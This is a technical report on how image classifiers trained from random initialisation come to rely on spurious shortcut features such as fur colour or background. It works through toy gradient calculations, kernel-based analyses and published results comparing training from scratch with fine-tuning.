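# Detecting spurious shortcut features in image classifiers trained from random initialisation

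## What a shortcut feature is and what it means to rely on one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules for telling the animals apart from labelled examples instead of having them written by a person. Those examples may contain another pattern besides the one the network is meant to learn. If nearly all the cats in the training photos have dark fur and nearly all the dogs have light fur, a network can score well by sorting the pictures by colour, and it will then label a white cat "dog".

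In that task, the animal's shape is the core feature, the property that defines the label. Fur colour is a shortcut feature. It correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define it, and the classifier uses it, often because colour is easier to learn than shape. Some researchers write "spurious feature" instead. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treat the two terms as largely synonymous, with "spurious" suggesting an accident of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" suggesting a feature that a model picks up easily.

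### From random weights to a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. It takes the pixel values of a picture, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and produces a score for each label. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Training from random initialisation, or "from scratch", starts with randomly drawn weights, so the first predictions are no better than guesses.

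Training needs a measure of error, the loss: a number that is small when the network gives the right label a high score and large when it does not. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers it. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times over the training images. The usual target is the average loss,

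L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where θ stands for all the weights, xᵢ for the i-th of n images, yᵢ for its label and ℓ for the loss on that one image. Nothing in the expression refers to shape or colour. Any property of the pixels that brings the average down will serve, and since every image counts the same, a rare kind of image has little effect on the total.

Training changes the whole network, including the layers before the final scores. A worked example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) plots test images by the internal features of a small network for telling cats from automobiles, so that images with similar features lie close together. About 62% of the images had a nearest neighbour of their own class when the network's weights were random, compared with 78% after training.

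Much published work instead starts from a pre-trained model, whose weights come from earlier training on another dataset, often the large photo collection ImageNet. The engineer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the new task. The choice of starting weights can determine whether a shortcut appears at all, so this report states them for each experiment below.

After training, the engineer measures the network's accuracy on a test set of images that were not used in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice of splitting one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so that both follow the same distribution. This test detects a network that has only memorised its training images.

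### Cats, dogs and fur colour

The cat-and-dog example is based on a real dataset. For *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), researchers hand-sorted 25,000 photographs from the competition site Kaggle into bright and dark animals, leaving dalmatians and other ambiguous cases out of the training sets. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) used a version in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs in the training set are dark. The table below shows the counts for 10,000 images, half of them cats. The last two columns give the result for an imaginary classifier that uses only fur colour, labelling every dark animal "cat" and every light one "dog".

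| Group | Images | Type of group | Answer from colour alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cats | 4,750 | majority | cat | 100% |
| Light cats | 250 | minority | dog | 0% |
| Dark dogs | 250 | minority | cat | 0% |
| Light dogs | 4,750 | majority | dog | 100% |
| All images | 10,000 | | | 95% |

Each group is one combination of label and shortcut feature. The shortcut feature agrees with the label in the majority groups and conflicts with it in the rarer minority groups. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses "majority" and "minority" in this sense. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. Here it is 0%, while overall accuracy is 95%.

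A second imaginary classifier uses only shape and misclassifies 5% of the animals in every group, so its worst-group accuracy is 95%. Its overall accuracy is also 95%, the same as the first classifier's, so overall accuracy cannot distinguish the two.

Real networks seldom rely on colour alone. On a test set with equal numbers of dark and light animals, Lim and colleagues found that a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, labelled 77% of the light cats "dog" but got 94% of the dark dogs right. Roughly, it labelled dark cats "cat" and everything else "dog", a rule that mixes colour with shape. On the 10,000 images above, that rule would get only the 250 light cats wrong, giving 97.5% accuracy overall, but worst-group accuracy would still be zero. It is unclear which starting weights produced the 77% and 94% figures. The paper's general settings specify an ImageNet-pre-trained network,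 but the figures fit better with its results for a ResNet-18 without pre-training, whose predictions depended on the mixed rule. The pre-trained version's predictions depended more on the true labels.

### Correlation, encoding and reliance

A network relies on a feature if its prediction changes when only that feature changes. People who report a shortcut may mean this, or they may mean that the feature correlates with the label or that the network encodes it, neither of which is reliance.

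Of the 5,000 dark animals in the table, 4,750 are cats, so a dark animal is a cat with probability 95%. This correlation is a property of the photographs, and anyone can find it by counting before a network exists. It makes a shortcut possible, but a network may or may not rely on it.

A network encodes a feature if one can recover that feature from the network's activations, the numbers that a layer produces for a given picture. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small second classifier that they train to predict the feature, say fur colour, from those numbers while the network stays fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, classes the result as correlational evidence, because later layers may never use the information even though it is present.

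Untrained networks show most clearly that a feature can be decoded from a network that does not rely on it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) showed pictures of coloured, textured shapes to two standard architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with random initial weights. A linear probe recovered colour perfectly from AlexNet's final convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. Neither network had been trained on any labels, so neither had learned a rule that could use colour.

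Even after training, a network can encode a feature without using it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, without pre-training, on images made of two stacked halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half defined the label and was harder to classify. Depending on the dataset, it showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half agreed with the label in every training image, accuracy on the worst of the four groups (combinations of top and bottom classes) was 0%, because the network relied entirely on the top digit. But a simple probe on the final convolutional layer, fitted on images with all four groups equally represented, still recovered the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and clothes, though not for the cars and trucks. So finding a feature with a probe, whether the core feature or the shortcut, doesn't prove that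 the classifier uses it.

A poor probe result also doesn't show that a network ignores a feature. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers, another type of image network, that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from parts of the network that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image changed predictions at places where probes recovered little. Whatever weights those networks started from, the results show that how well a probe can read a feature from part of a network doesn't establish whether that part affects the answer.

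Reliance is a fact about what the output does when somebody intervenes. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to "cat" for a photograph x, and take two versions of that photograph that differ in fur colour and in nothing else. Then

R(x) = f(x with dark fur) − f(x with light fur).

R is 1 on every image for the colour-only classifier and 0 for the shape-only classifier. It usually falls between these values. If a cat gets a score of 0.95 with dark fur and 0.60 with light fur, R is 0.35. The classifier relies on colour to some degree, but it answers "cat" both times. If the two scores are 0.70 and 0.30, the answer also changes, which is called a prediction flip. Averaging the absolute value of R over many photographs gives a single figure for the classifier.

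Both versions need to show the same animal. Suppose we instead compared the average output on all dark photographs in the collection with the average on all light ones. A classifier that identified animals perfectly by shape alone would label 95% of the dark photographs and 5% of the light ones "cat". It would appear to rely heavily on colour, although the gap would come entirely from cats being more common in the dark photographs.

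Changing one feature and nothing else is harder than it looks from the formula. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by blacking out the top half of their stacked images, but noted that a classifier may still treat the black half as evidence for a "1", since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Researchers who generate their own data can avoid such edits. In an experiment on strings of binary digits, Hermann and Lampinen measured the use of one feature on test data in which the other no longer predicted the label. Hermann and colleagues used artificial data with two features and tested each classifier on an evenly spaced grid of feature values. Their score is the classifier's agreement with the shortcut minus its agreement with the core feature, on a scale from −1 to +1. They then subtract the score of the best possible classifier, because some use of the shortcut is correct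 when neither feature predicts the label perfectly. In the fur-colour task, the score to subtract is zero because shape always determines the label.

Whether a classifier appears to rely on a feature can depend on how the images are altered to test it. Geirhos and colleagues and Hermann and colleagues both repeat the well-known claim that networks trained on ImageNet use texture more than shape, so that they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as "elephant". That test puts two features in conflict and records which one the network follows. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the claim by suppressing one feature at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains. In its tests, lightly shuffling an image's patches, which disturbs shape, reduced accuracy more for models trained from scratch than for fine-tuned models, while heavy shuffling in several cases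 reduced it less. A claim that a classifier relies on a feature is therefore incomplete without a description of the images tested and the change made to them.

### Why a test set with the same skew misses the problem

A random split gives the test set about the same skew as the training set. Of 1,000 test images from the cat-and-dog collection, about 25 would be light cats and 25 dark dogs, so misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by only five percentage points. The colour-only classifier scores 95%, the same as the imperfect shape-based classifier. On a test set with equal numbers of images in all four groups, the colour-only classifier would score 50%, while the shape-based classifier would still score 95%.

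Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons at the other two corners. At least three rules fit such data, because the images can be classified by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. These rules give the same answers on images from the same source, so testing on such images can't distinguish them. The network was a plain three-layer one, and the description mentions no pre-training. It did very well on new images of the same kind but no better than random guessing once position no longer matched the label.

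Measurements on photographs show the same pattern, though the figures here all come from pre-trained models, so they aren't evidence about training from scratch. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) covers eight networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, four of them on skewed data. Those four scored high on test sets with the same skew but 17 to 25 points lower on unskewed ones. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to separate waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. Average test accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the correlated attribute, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

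Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, write that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere. They call the outcome the Clever Hans effect, a common name in this literature, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner. Hans got 89% of the answers right when he could see the person asking, and 6% when he could not.

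When a feature correlates perfectly with the label, the training data contain no minority group on which a classifier could fail, so the test images have to come from outside the skewed collection. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) describes training sets in which the share of dark dogs varies in steps from 0% to 100%, and the share of dark cats varies in the opposite direction. At either end, colour matches the label perfectly. *Network Randomization* (2019) used the same photographs to train a ResNet-18, without ImageNet weights, on only bright dogs and dark cats. The test set contained only dark dogs and bright cats, so a classifier that relied on colour alone would get every test image wrong.

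## How a skewed dataset makes the shortcut the easier feature to learn

The fur-colour skew in the cat-and-dog photographs was deliberate, but most datasets become skewed unintentionally, through the choice of subjects, the place and equipment, or the labelling.

### Where the skew comes from

The choice of subjects skews CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits. About 15% of its 162,770 training portraits carry the label "blond hair". *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) reports that 94% of these show people the annotators did not label male. That leaves roughly 1,500 portraits of blond men among some 24,000 portraits of blond people.

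Backgrounds also skew datasets. A wildlife camera stays in one spot, so the animals that live there always appear in front of the same trees and rocks. Beery, Van Horn and Perona studied such photographs in 2018, and Hermann and colleagues list that work among several studies in which networks classified images by background instead of by object. Similarly, if one hospital treats sicker patients than another, the marks its scanner leaves on every X-ray predict the diagnosis.

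Annotators can introduce a correlation that the scenes do not contain. Ramaswamy and colleagues noticed that some people labelled both "male" and "young" in CelebA look older than some labelled neither. The annotators seem to have judged age by different standards for men and women. Adding more portraits labelled in the same way would not remove that skew.

### Predictivity and availability

Whether a network picks up such a correlation depends on two properties of the feature. Predictivity is how well the feature alone predicts the label in the training data. In the cat-and-dog task, it is 95% for fur colour and 100% for shape. Availability is how easily a network learns the feature from the pixels, so unlike predictivity, it depends on the network as well as the images.

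In real photographs the two vary together, so Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set each one separately. Every example starts as two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, each drawn from a bell curve centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other. The further apart the centres, the more often the sign of the number gives the right label, and this share is the predictivity. They then turned the pair into an input of 100 numbers,

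x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions of length one. Raising α_s gives the shortcut a larger trace in the input without making it a better guide to the label.

The experiments used eight-layer networks trained from random initialisation on 3,200 examples, with ten runs for each setting and the core feature's predictivity fixed at 0.9. When the core feature and the shortcut were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was large enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. In one example, the bias score was 0.53 on the scale described earlier. The bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with a nonlinear step between layers, while purely linear networks showed little bias.

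Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square on each image and used the colour of each shape as a feature. A randomly initialised ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it covered four times the area of the square, even when the circle's colour was the less predictive of the two. They also trained this network from scratch on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or turning the background grey raised that accuracy again. Some of the background's influence therefore comes from its area and colour, in addition to its correlation with the label.

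When researchers can't enlarge a feature at will, they can still test which of two features a classifier learns more easily. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for pairs of CelebA attributes. In one training set, half the portraits had both attributes and half had neither, so a classifier could get every label right using either attribute alone. They then tested the classifier on portraits with all four combinations in equal numbers and checked which attribute its predictions matched better. In a second training set, each portrait had exactly one of the two attributes. They called an attribute easier only if the predictions matched it better after training on each set. Gender expression, meaning the gender annotators perceived, was easier to learn than every other attribute tested except glasses and hats. "Young" was harder than all but four. The classifiers were ResNet-50s pre-trained on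 ImageNet, so this ranking may not hold for networks trained from scratch.

### One gradient step with two features

A small calculation shows how size can outweigh predictivity from the first step of training. Let the label y be +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and reduce each photograph to two numbers,

x₁ = a·y and x₂ = b·z.

The first is the core feature. It has size a and always has the sign of the label. The second is the shortcut. It has size b, and z equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Size stands in for availability here, and p is the shortcut's predictivity. The classifier computes the score f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Its loss on one image is log(1 + e^(−y·f)), the usual cross-entropy loss for two classes. Both weights start at zero. (A deep network needs random starting weights, because at zero most of its layers would receive no gradient.)

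At zero weights, each image pushes the weights by ½·y·x. For the core feature, the average push is ½a. For the shortcut, the majority images push one way and the minority images the other, which leaves ½b(2p − 1). After one step with learning rate η the weights are

w₁ = (η/2)·a and w₂ = (η/2)·b(2p − 1).

Multiplying an image's score by its label gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. The margins are now

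majority: (η/2)·[a² + b²(2p − 1)]

minority: (η/2)·[a² − b²(2p − 1)].

A feature's size counts twice, because a larger feature receives a larger weight, which then multiplies a larger input. With a = 1, b = 2 and p = 0.95, the brackets are 4.6 for the majority and −2.6 for the minority. The classifier therefore gets every minority image wrong, although the core feature alone would have classified them all correctly.

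Predictions reverse whenever b²(2p − 1) exceeds a², where a is the size of the core feature, b is the size of the shortcut, and p is the shortcut's predictivity. At p = 0.95, this happens when the shortcut is only about 5% larger than the core feature. If the shortcut is twice as large, it happens at any predictivity above 62.5%.

### Why further training does not always remove the shortcut

In this example, longer training would correct the classifier's reliance on the shortcut. If η = 2, the margin is now 4.6 for a majority image and −2.6 for a minority image. The loss function scales each image's push on the weights by 1/(1 + e^margin), which is about 0.01 for a majority image and 0.93 for a minority image. Minority images are only 5% of the data but supply more than four fifths of the push, which raises the core weight and lowers the shortcut weight. On the eleventh step the minority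 margin turns positive, and the classifier labels every image correctly. From then on the core weight grows without limit while the shortcut weight levels off near 0.74, so the shortcut's share of the score shrinks towards zero.

If training had stopped within the first ten steps, the classifier would have had a worst-group accuracy of 0% but an overall accuracy of 95% on a validation set with the same skew. A deep network can learn the shortcut far more than ten steps before it learns the core feature.

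The repair also depends on having minority images. If p = 1, every image pushes both weights in the same direction, their ratio never changes, and an image with conflicting features keeps a margin proportional to a² − b² however long training lasts. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) tested nearly this case by adding a 4×4-pixel white patch, whose position always matched the class, to four standard small-image datasets. They mention no pre-training in their description of the networks. Accuracy was almost perfect on test images with the patch and much lower without it, and the gap grew with longer training. The gap was largest for vision transformers and smallest for convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

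When the core feature is noisy, the shortcut remains useful even after full training. Suppose shape is sometimes hard to make out, so x₁ is a·y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and keep a = 1 and p = 0.95. A classifier that used x₁ alone would get 2.3% of the images wrong in every group. The classifier with the lowest cross-entropy loss uses both features and gets 0.3% of the majority and 10.3% of the minority wrong, or 0.8% overall. More training or more data of the same kind would not change these error rates, because the loss is already at its minimum. The shortcut's size b does not affect them either, because a fully trained linear classifier can make up for size by adjusting the weight. This fits the small bias that Hermann and colleagues measured in linear networks.

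A classifier can also get the minority images right by memorising them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, added 298 inputs of pure noise to the two-feature example, with a shortcut ten times the size of the core feature. They trained a linear classifier, without pre-training, on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut matched the label 90% of the time. It fitted every training example, but after 50,000 passes through the training data its accuracy was still below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was about 90% for the group that was the majority in training and 30% for the minority.

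The noise in each training example can identify that example. Suppose that the classifier adds up the noise of the k minority examples, each multiplied by its label, and uses the sum as weights. For a minority example from the training set, the sum includes that example's own noise, so the margin rises in proportion to d, the number of inputs. For any other example, the contributions mostly cancel, and their total is of the order of √(kd). With enough inputs, the classifier can therefore correct its predictions on the minority training examples without disturbing those on the majority. The noise in a new minority example is not in the sum, so the shortcut determines the prediction.

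The classifier memorised in this way with only 300 weights for 1,000 training examples, although people often blame this kind of memorising on networks that have more weights than examples. A penalty on large weights, the usual remedy for memorising, did not solve the problem. In a version with 800 inputs, Puli and colleagues raised test accuracy to about 50% with a very small penalty, and larger penalties made it worse. A large feature needs only a small weight, so a penalty on weights favours the shortcut.

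### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to fit a simple function, such as a straight line, before a complicated one. Puli and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues proved in 2020 that a neural network learns a linear feature before a nonlinear one within its first pass through the data. In the same year, Hermann and Lampinen found networks that relied on a less predictive feature with a linear relation to the label when a more predictive one had a nonlinear relation. Hermann and colleagues later varied this kind of complexity directly by passing the core feature through several layers of a fixed random network before adding it to the input, which keeps the information but makes it harder to recover. Networks trained from random initialisation preferred the shortcut, which was easier to recover.

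Simplicity bias describes the beginning of training. Puli and colleagues object that it does not explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later. It also does not apply to their example, where both features are linear and differ only in size.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The paper's simplified model has two features within one class. A fraction of the examples contain both features, and the rest contain only the first. As the network learns the frequent feature, the loss on all these examples falls, which shrinks the gradient for learning the rarer one. The network can still learn the rarer feature, but it takes much longer.

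*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. Its opening experiment trains a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, without pre-training, on two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. When the crescents interlock, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap through which a straight line can pass. The network then separates the groups by the horizontal coordinate alone, with a boundary very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard regularisers did not restore the curved boundary.

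For a simplified network with two partly overlapping features, Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one, which is how they define starvation. Starvation isn't always harmful, because ignoring the weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant one is as reliable in later use as in training. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty of (λ/2)·f², where f is the network's output, so that no image can reach a very large score through one feature.

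The same mechanism operates in the two-feature example. The majority images make up 95% of the evidence that shape predicts the label, but after one step they supply only about 1% of the gradient they would if they were badly misclassified. The classifier then has to learn the core feature mainly from the remaining 5%, which a larger network can memorise.

### Learning speed and final weights

In February 2026, Lim and colleagues gave a formula linking a skewed dataset to learning speed. They used the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), which measures how much a gradient step on image x′ changes the network's output on image x. In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so the network learns each of the kernel's eigenvectors independently of the others. Each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs across the training images. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error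 in pattern i shrinks as e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

Lim and colleagues worked this out for linear networks, whose kernel is proportional to the ordinary dot product of two inputs, and for data that form clusters. Cluster k holds a fraction πₖ of the images and has centre μₖ and variance σₖ². The eigenvalues are

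λᵢ = Σₖ πₖσₖ² + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is an eigenvalue of the matrix Σₖ πₖμₖμₖᵀ. A heavier cluster contributes more to this matrix, so the network learns directions that point towards heavy clusters first.

Suppose the cluster centres have length one and are at right angles to each other, and all clusters have the same variance σ². Then cluster k has eigenvalue σ² + πₖ, and the trained network's weight on its direction is ±πₖ/(σ² + πₖ), with the sign set by the label. The table applies this to the proportions of the cat-and-dog data, with πₖ = 0.475 for each of the two majority clusters and πₖ = 0.025 for each of the two minority clusters.

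| | High variance (σ² = 0.1) | Low variance (σ² = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue, majority | 0.575 | 0.476 |
| Eigenvalue, minority | 0.125 | 0.026 |
| Ratio of learning speeds | 4.6 | 18.3 |
| Final weight, majority | 0.83 | 0.998 |
| Final weight, minority | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Ratio of final weights | 4.1 | 1.04 |

When images in the same group vary little, the network learns the majority direction 18 times as fast as the minority direction, but given enough time the minority direction almost catches up. When they vary a lot, the speeds differ less, but the final weights differ by a factor of four, and the trained classifier gets about 98.5% of new majority images right and 70% of new minority images. A large difference in learning speed therefore does not by itself mean a large difference in the finished network, because the variation within each group determines how much of the imbalance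 remains.

Hermann and colleagues had already used the same kernel to prove that a two-layer ReLU network is biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features, while a linear network is not. Their proof assumes very small variance, which Lim and colleagues call risky for real data. The assumption matters because, as the table shows, a linear network ends up with nearly equal weights at low variance.

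Clusters at right angles cannot reproduce the reversal seen in the two-feature example. A minority cluster's weight is small there, but it has the correct sign. Light cats are a different case, because they share their fur colour with thousands of light dogs. To model that, put the four centres at (±a, ±b), with variance σ² in both features. Write q for 2p − 1. The same least-squares calculation then gives an average minority margin proportional to

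a²b²(1 − q²) + σ²(a² − b²q).

The second bracket is the result of the single gradient step. With a = 1, b = 2 and p = 0.95, the expression equals 0.76 − 2.6σ², which is negative when σ² exceeds about 0.29. Full training corrects the first step when the clusters are tight, but when they are widely spread, it leaves the two weights in almost the same proportion as after one step.

Lim and colleagues checked the theory on small nonlinear networks without pre-training. In a two-layer network that separated four clusters in a plane, the boundary favoured the heavier clusters when the variance was large, but the cluster weights had no effect when the variance was tiny. They also split the output of a small convolutional network into its kernel components and mapped which pixels each one depended on. The components with the largest eigenvalues depended on a planted corner patch in digit images and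 on the background in Waterbirds. In CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, they depended more on the edges of the face or the background than on the hair.

For larger networks, they measured availability as the alignment between the kernel K and a set of labels g, calculated as gᵀKg divided by the squared length of g and the overall size of K. On the digit images, this measure rose as they enlarged the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels. Most of their runs on photographs started from ImageNet weights, and on the cats and dogs, the starting weights affected whether the shortcut label or the true label was more available.

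One run went against the simple account that a network relies on the feature it learns most easily. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on Waterbirds with the birds shrunk by 40%. The network began by labelling every image "landbird", since 78% of the training images were landbirds. The background had lower availability than the true label throughout, yet the network's final predictions on test images followed the background more closely than the bird. A measure of what a network learns quickly can therefore miss the shortcut it ends up using. Lim and colleagues suspect that the background overtook the "always landbird" rule because it was more predictive (95% against 78%), but they leave the question open.

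### Are large margins the cause?

Puli and colleagues trace the problem to the loss function. When a linear classifier can fit all the training data, many different weight settings do so. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the settings that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

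In Puli and colleagues' noisy two-feature example, using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. Using the shortcut and memorising the k minority examples gives a sum of roughly 1/B² + 4k/d, where B is the size of the shortcut. With B = 10, k = 25 and d = 10,000, that is about 0.02. They prove that, with high probability, the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the minority makes up less than a tenth of the data and both B and d are large enough. The required sizes are large because one constant in the proof is in the hundreds of thousands, so the theorem does not cover their own experiment with 300 inputs, which is separate evidence.

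They also prove a converse. If a linear classifier with fewer weights than examples gives every training example exactly the same margin, it uses only the core feature. This suggests penalising large margins. They tried four such penalties, including spectral decoupling, and all four raised worst-group accuracy on photographs. Averaged over two runs, it rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. Work on these two benchmarks usually fine-tunes ImageNet weights, so the gains may not carry over to training from scratch.

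Lim and colleagues answer that margins cannot be the whole cause. They prove that, as the spectral-decoupling penalty grows, a linear network trained with cross-entropy ends up with its weights in the same proportions as one trained with squared error. Adding the penalty to squared error does not change these proportions. Squared error gives no incentive for large margins, but it still favours the majority, as the table above shows. In experiments consistent with this, they trained two-layer networks without pre-training to classify digits whose colour matched the label 95% of the time. On balanced test images, these networks scored about 92% whether trained with cross-entropy, squared error or spectral decoupling, compared with over 98% for networks trained on ordinary digits.

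The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the core feature. In Puli and colleagues' example, its value is exactly +1 or −1, so a classifier can give every image the same margin, and squared error would find that solution too. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, every direction is noisy, so no linear classifier can give every image the same margin. The expression 0.76 − 2.6σ² covers both cases. At σ² = 0, squared error puts no weight on the shortcut, and as σ² grows, the shortcut returns even though squared error does not favour large margins. A cat's shape varies a great deal with pose, breed and camera angle, so the noisy case is the more plausible model of photographs, though neither paper measures how noisy the core feature is in a real dataset.

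Studies disagree on whether a higher learning rate reduces reliance on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues found that a larger learning rate together with stronger weight decay improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about 20 points, and they attribute this to unstable training that keeps margins from growing. Suhail and Sethi found that high learning rates increased reliance on the planted patch. Their patch matched the class in every training image, so even equal margins would not have favoured the digit or object over the patch. In CelebA, which includes exceptions such as blond men, limiting the margins on the majority images keeps them contributing to the gradient, so the network has more evidence from which to learn the hair itself.

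## What difference random starting weights make

Training from random weights strengthens some shortcuts and weakens others. Most studies compare it with fine-tuning from ImageNet weights, and most of their results are consistent with the idea that a network relies more on features its starting weights already encode, whether those are core features or shortcuts.

### How a head start changes training

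In the previous section's two-feature example (core feature of size 1, shortcut of size 2, predictivity 95%), both weights started at zero, and the classifier got every minority image wrong until the eleventh step. Suppose instead that earlier training on another dataset had given the core feature a weight of 3 and the shortcut zero. Every image would then start with a margin of 3. The shortcut's weight would still rise, but the minority margin would never fall below 1.5, so the classifier would get every image right throughout. If the earlier training had given the shortcut a weight of 1.5 and the core feature zero, the classifier would get the minority images wrong until the fifteenth step.

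All three starts lead to the same final shortcut weight, about 0.74. The classifier uses logistic regression, so every gradient step adds a multiple of each training image to the weights. The starting weights therefore have a lasting effect only along directions absent from the training images. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) analyses logistic regression and then reports experiments on synthetic and natural data. Its rule of thumb is that pre-training can help a model extrapolate beyond its training data but does not address failures caused by a biased dataset.

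Starting weights can matter more in deep networks because many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Engineers also usually stop training long before the network has learned the slower features as well as the faster ones.

### Evidence that random weights make shortcuts worse

Lim and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on the skewed cats and dogs images, one from random weights and one from ImageNet weights. In the network that started from random weights, their kernel-based measure of availability was higher for the mixed rule described earlier (dark cats are "cat", everything else is "dog") than for the true label, both early and late in training. In the pre-trained network, it was lower for the mixed rule than for the true label throughout training. The two networks' test predictions differed in the same way.

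Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to the many cats and dogs in ImageNet. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of starting from weights that already distinguish the two animals, and pre-training on unrelated pictures might not give the same benefit. They report training curves but not accuracies for each group, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, give error rates for more networks and datasets. They trained two versions of each network, one on clean data, in which the shortcut did not predict the label, and one on skewed data, in which it did. They tested both versions on clean images. The damage done by the skew is how much higher the error was for the version trained on skewed data.

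They used three datasets. The first was CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. They blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each picture, either strongly or weakly, and in the skewed version the digit matched the class. In Waterbirds the shortcut was the background, and in CelebA it was gender, which stood in for hair colour. The table gives their results for the stronger of two skews, in which the shortcut agreed with the label in at least 127 of every 128 training images. Each pair of figures is the test error after clean training and after skewed training, averaged over five runs. DeiT-Ti is a small vision transformer, and the other two models are convolutional networks.

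| Dataset | Network | Fine-tuned, error (%) | From scratch, error (%) | Damage, fine-tuned (points) | Damage, from scratch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, weak digit | DeiT-Ti | 3.2 → 7.8 | 18.4 → 25.2 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| | ResNet-18 | 4.1 → 11.3 | 6.7 → 35.1 | 7.2 | 28.4 |
| | VGG-11 | 6.9 → 29.2 | 6.7 → 46.1 | 22.3 | 39.4 |
| CIFAR-10, strong digit | DeiT-Ti | 3.4 → 17.5 | 18.7 → 63.3 | 14.1 | 44.6 |
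| | ResNet-18 | 4.3 → 25.3 | 7.0 → 48.4 | 21.0 | 41.4 |
| | VGG-11 | 7.2 → 52.4 | 7.0 → 57.5 | 45.2 | 50.5 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | 2.1 → 18.2 | 7.1 → 36.7 | 16.1 | 29.6 |
| | VGG-11 | 2.5 → 25.3 | 4.9 → 35.2 | 22.8 | 30.3 |
| CelebA | DeiT-Ti | 5.8 → 20.4 | 7.1 → 22.3 | 14.6 | 15.2 |
| | ResNet-18 | 5.9 → 19.4 | 6.3 → 21.4 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| | VGG-11 | 6.0 → 21.3 | 6.3 → 20.5 | 15.3 | 14.2 |

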